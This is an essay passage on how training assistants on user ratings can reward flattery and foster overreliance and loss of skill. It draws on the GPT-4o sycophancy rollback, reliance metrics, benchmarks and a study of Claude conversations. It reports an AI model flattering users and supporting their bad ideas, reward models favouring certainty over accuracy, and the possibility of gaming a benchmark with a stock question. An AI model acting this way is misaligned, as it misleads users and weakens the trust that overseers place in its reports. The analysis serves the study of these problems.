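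One common method trains a model on ratings. People compare or score replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best the assistant can do is to give each reply with a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(rating ÷ β)

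Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets ratings change the assistant more. Suppose the assistant gives a finished answer half the time and a hint half the time, users rate these 0.9 and 0.6, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a finished answer by e³, or about 20, so the share of hints falls from 50% to about 5%.

These ratings measure how people feel when the reply arrives. Suppose that, for someone who wants to learn, lost practice later subtracts 0.2 from the value of a finished answer, and improved skill later adds 0.3 to the value of a hint. The totals are then 0.7 for the answer and 0.9 for the hint. If training used these totals, the share of hints would rise to about 88%. For the warehouse manager, the later effects don't matter, and the original ratings lead to the right behaviour. But if the trainee gives the same ratings as the manager because she too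 is pleased to see working code, the assistant can't learn from the ratings to treat the two people differently.

People sometimes prefer help that serves them less well. Office workers, for example, wrote better briefs with a scaffolded writing assistant but rated it as less helpful. Training can also make it harder for people to adjust their trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which human raters often preferred confident replies whether or not they were correct, and reward models favoured certainty over accuracy. An assistant trained on such judgments will sound equally sure of claims it is likely to get right and claims it is likely to get wrong.

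In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and supported their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

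This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The failure was unusually easy to notice because users could post the assistant's ridiculous compliments online within minutes. A loss of skill may not show until much later, so an update that made people slightly more dependent could get good ratings, do well in trials and stay in place.

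Developers also earn more when people use their products more. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but want people to return to it only because it adds real value to their lives, as a trusted friend does. The endorsement standard needs a rule like this because a company could easily persuade itself that its heaviest users would endorse their habits.

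### Optional learning modes

Developers can serve learners without slowing everyone else down by offering a separate mode. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude. All three lead users through a problem with questions and explanations instead of simply giving the answer.

Learning modes fit the endorsement standard well, because a person who turns one on has said what kind of help she wants. Getting people to use them is difficult. There is little public evidence on how many users turn them on by themselves. The closest comes from comparing the tutoring trials in Tennessee and Sierra Leone, which suggests that uptake depends on a teacher building the tutor into lessons. People who choose a learning mode would also probably have practised anyway.

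Low uptake limits how much even a good mode can reduce users' loss of skill. If 5% of users turned one on and it halved their loss, the average loss across all users would fall by only 2.5%. If the mode were on by default and 60% of users left it on, the average would fall by 30%, assuming it worked as well for them. But many of the other 40% would be annoyed, and some would move to a competitor.

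A user also has to turn the mode on just when she most wants a quick answer. She might choose better in advance. The analyst could save an instruction on a quiet afternoon, such as "When I ask about a holiday adjustment, ask for my estimate first." She could still override it before the Christmas orders. The setting would then match what she wants on reflection, which is closer to Askell and Carlsmith's standard than a choice made under pressure.

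### Measuring what assistants do

If developers want to train assistants to avoid harmful dependence, they need to measure it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures don't suit chatbots. One of these is the weight of advice, which shows how far someone moves towards the AI's estimate:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an analyst expects a holiday to raise sales by 8%, the assistant says 15%, and she settles on 13%, the weight she gave its advice is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. This measure works when she starts with a number and gets one piece of advice. In an ordinary conversation, she may have no first estimate. She might also reject the assistant's figure but adopt its idea of comparing the weather in previous years, and it would be hard to say how much she had relied on the assistant.

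One proposal is to track how much of the AI's work survives in the final version, how its influence changes over a conversation, and how often users verify its claims. The proposal also includes calibration curves, which compare how often people rely on outputs with how often those outputs are correct. For example, if the assistant's baselines are right 95% of the time and its holiday adjustments 60%, an analyst who accepts 95% of both isn't adjusting their trust to reliability. Calibration curves would directly test the constitution's standard for trust.

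Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome. Reliance would be appropriate if the user achieved her goal, and overreliance if she didn't. This measure can be used for advice that has no single correct answer, but it has two problems. An unexpected heatwave can make a forecast wrong even though the analyst was right to rely on it. And a person who gets working code from an assistant every day achieves her goal every day, so her reliance would count as appropriate even if she was forgetting how to program. They suggest measuring learning as well, which is essential if the aim is to detect dependence.

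Their paper proposes these measures but doesn't report rates for particular models. It classifies 1,339 incidents from a public database, using three language models that had to agree, and finds that overreliance has accounted for a sustained share of reported incidents over the past decade. The database can't show how often people overrely on an assistant, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and it covers older kinds of AI as well as chatbots.

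*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links records of people's interactions with a chatbot to measurements of their overreliance, and identifies five patterns of behaviour that correspond to it. The eventual aim is to detect overreliance as it happens. An assistant could then add friction only for users who seemed to be accepting answers without reading them, though it would sometimes interrupt people who had good reason to move quickly.

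*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants support human agency. It uses language models to write and check simulated user messages, and then to score each assistant's replies. The benchmark covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the least supportive on avoiding value manipulation, a difference that a single total score would not show. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

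These tests are useful to developers because they are cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But they measure whether a reply appears to encourage learning, without checking whether a real person learns from it. An assistant could score higher by adding "Would you like to try this yourself?" to every answer, even if every user ignored the question.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search about 1.5 million real Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened after the conversation. The severe form occurred in roughly one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common. The researchers also found severe reliance or dependency, in which users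 seemed unable to manage without the assistant, in about one conversation in 2,500.

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 a day that showed severe dependency. They are also a poor measure of deskilling. The accountant would never be counted, because his request for a formula looks the same whether or not he could still write one.

The study's most important result for training is that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. When there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or sent a personal message the AI had scripted, their ratings fell below average, and some expressed regret. Users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Only some users leave ratings, and cases with visible consequences were rare. Still, the pattern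 is what one would expect if ratings reflect immediate satisfaction, and it suggests that waiting longer to ask for a rating would only partly solve the problem.

### Should users or developers make the change?

Ibrahim and colleagues expect user education to have diminishing returns if the systems themselves encourage overreliance. Their position is persuasive because each user has to follow the advice herself, even when she is tired, while a change in how a model is trained affects all its users at once, including those who have never heard of overreliance.

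But a developer can't train an assistant to prevent skill loss without measuring it, and skill loss is hard to measure from conversations. The developer also doesn't know which skills a particular job requires. The analyst's manager knows that the analyst has to judge promotions herself and can stop cleaning data by hand, whereas the assistant only receives two requests for help with a spreadsheet. Users and their managers will therefore always have to do some of the work of protecting the skills a job requires.

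The measurement problem is at least manageable, because a randomized trial with volunteers, like the one Fan proposes, wouldn't have to include every user. A common rule of thumb is that detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about 16 ÷ d² people per group. Detecting a small difference of 0.1 would therefore require about 1,600 people in each of two groups, which is not many for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Developers could use the results to choose which defaults to train for, even if nobody could calculate a skill score for every conversation.

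### Is chat the wrong form?

Another view is that the problem is the chat window. A person types a request and gets back something that looks finished, with no obvious place for her own estimate and no separation between facts, assumptions and guesses. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that human-like language can also make the system seem more competent than it is, and that typing indicators and text appearing word by word add to this false impression. They suggest controls that let the user and the AI each propose, evaluate and change parts of the work. For the forecast, this might be a table in which the assistant fills in the baseline and leaves the holiday column empty for the analyst.

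The tool for checking web agents and the scaffolded writing assistant provide some evidence for this view. But designers can build such tools only for tasks they have anticipated, while people can use a chat window for almost anything. Chat also doesn't prevent learning. In Shen and Tamkin's coding trial, people who asked the assistant conceptual questions did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. Another interface could also encourage more dependence than chat, since a button that completes the whole table would require less thought than a typed request.

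A specialised interface makes most sense for work that people repeat, such as a forecast made every Monday. For occasional requests, how the model has learned to reply matters more, and changing the interface won't correct a model that has learned to please users.

### The charge of paternalism

The strongest objection to teaching by default is that adults can decide for themselves what to learn. Someone who asks for code and gets a question about loops has good reason to feel patronised. This may be hardest on people with few alternatives, such as a small shop owner who can't afford a programmer and has twenty minutes before opening. Askell and Carlsmith share this concern, and warn Claude against being condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions and giving watered-down help without saying so. They also write that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice.

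A developer whose assistant always gives the full answer still influences people, because that is also a default with consequences users didn't choose. Respecting people's choices doesn't always mean saving them effort. An assistant that hands finished code to a trainee who said she wanted to learn overrides her choice.

The objection rules out secretly withholding help, and making adults work for an answer they have clearly asked for. It is much weaker against a default that gives the full answer, briefly offers to explain it, and remembers if the user declines. An employer can reasonably have the assistant give trainees hints instead of full answers, because the employer is partly responsible for teaching them, as long as the trainees know about the setting and can get a full answer from someone when the work is urgent.
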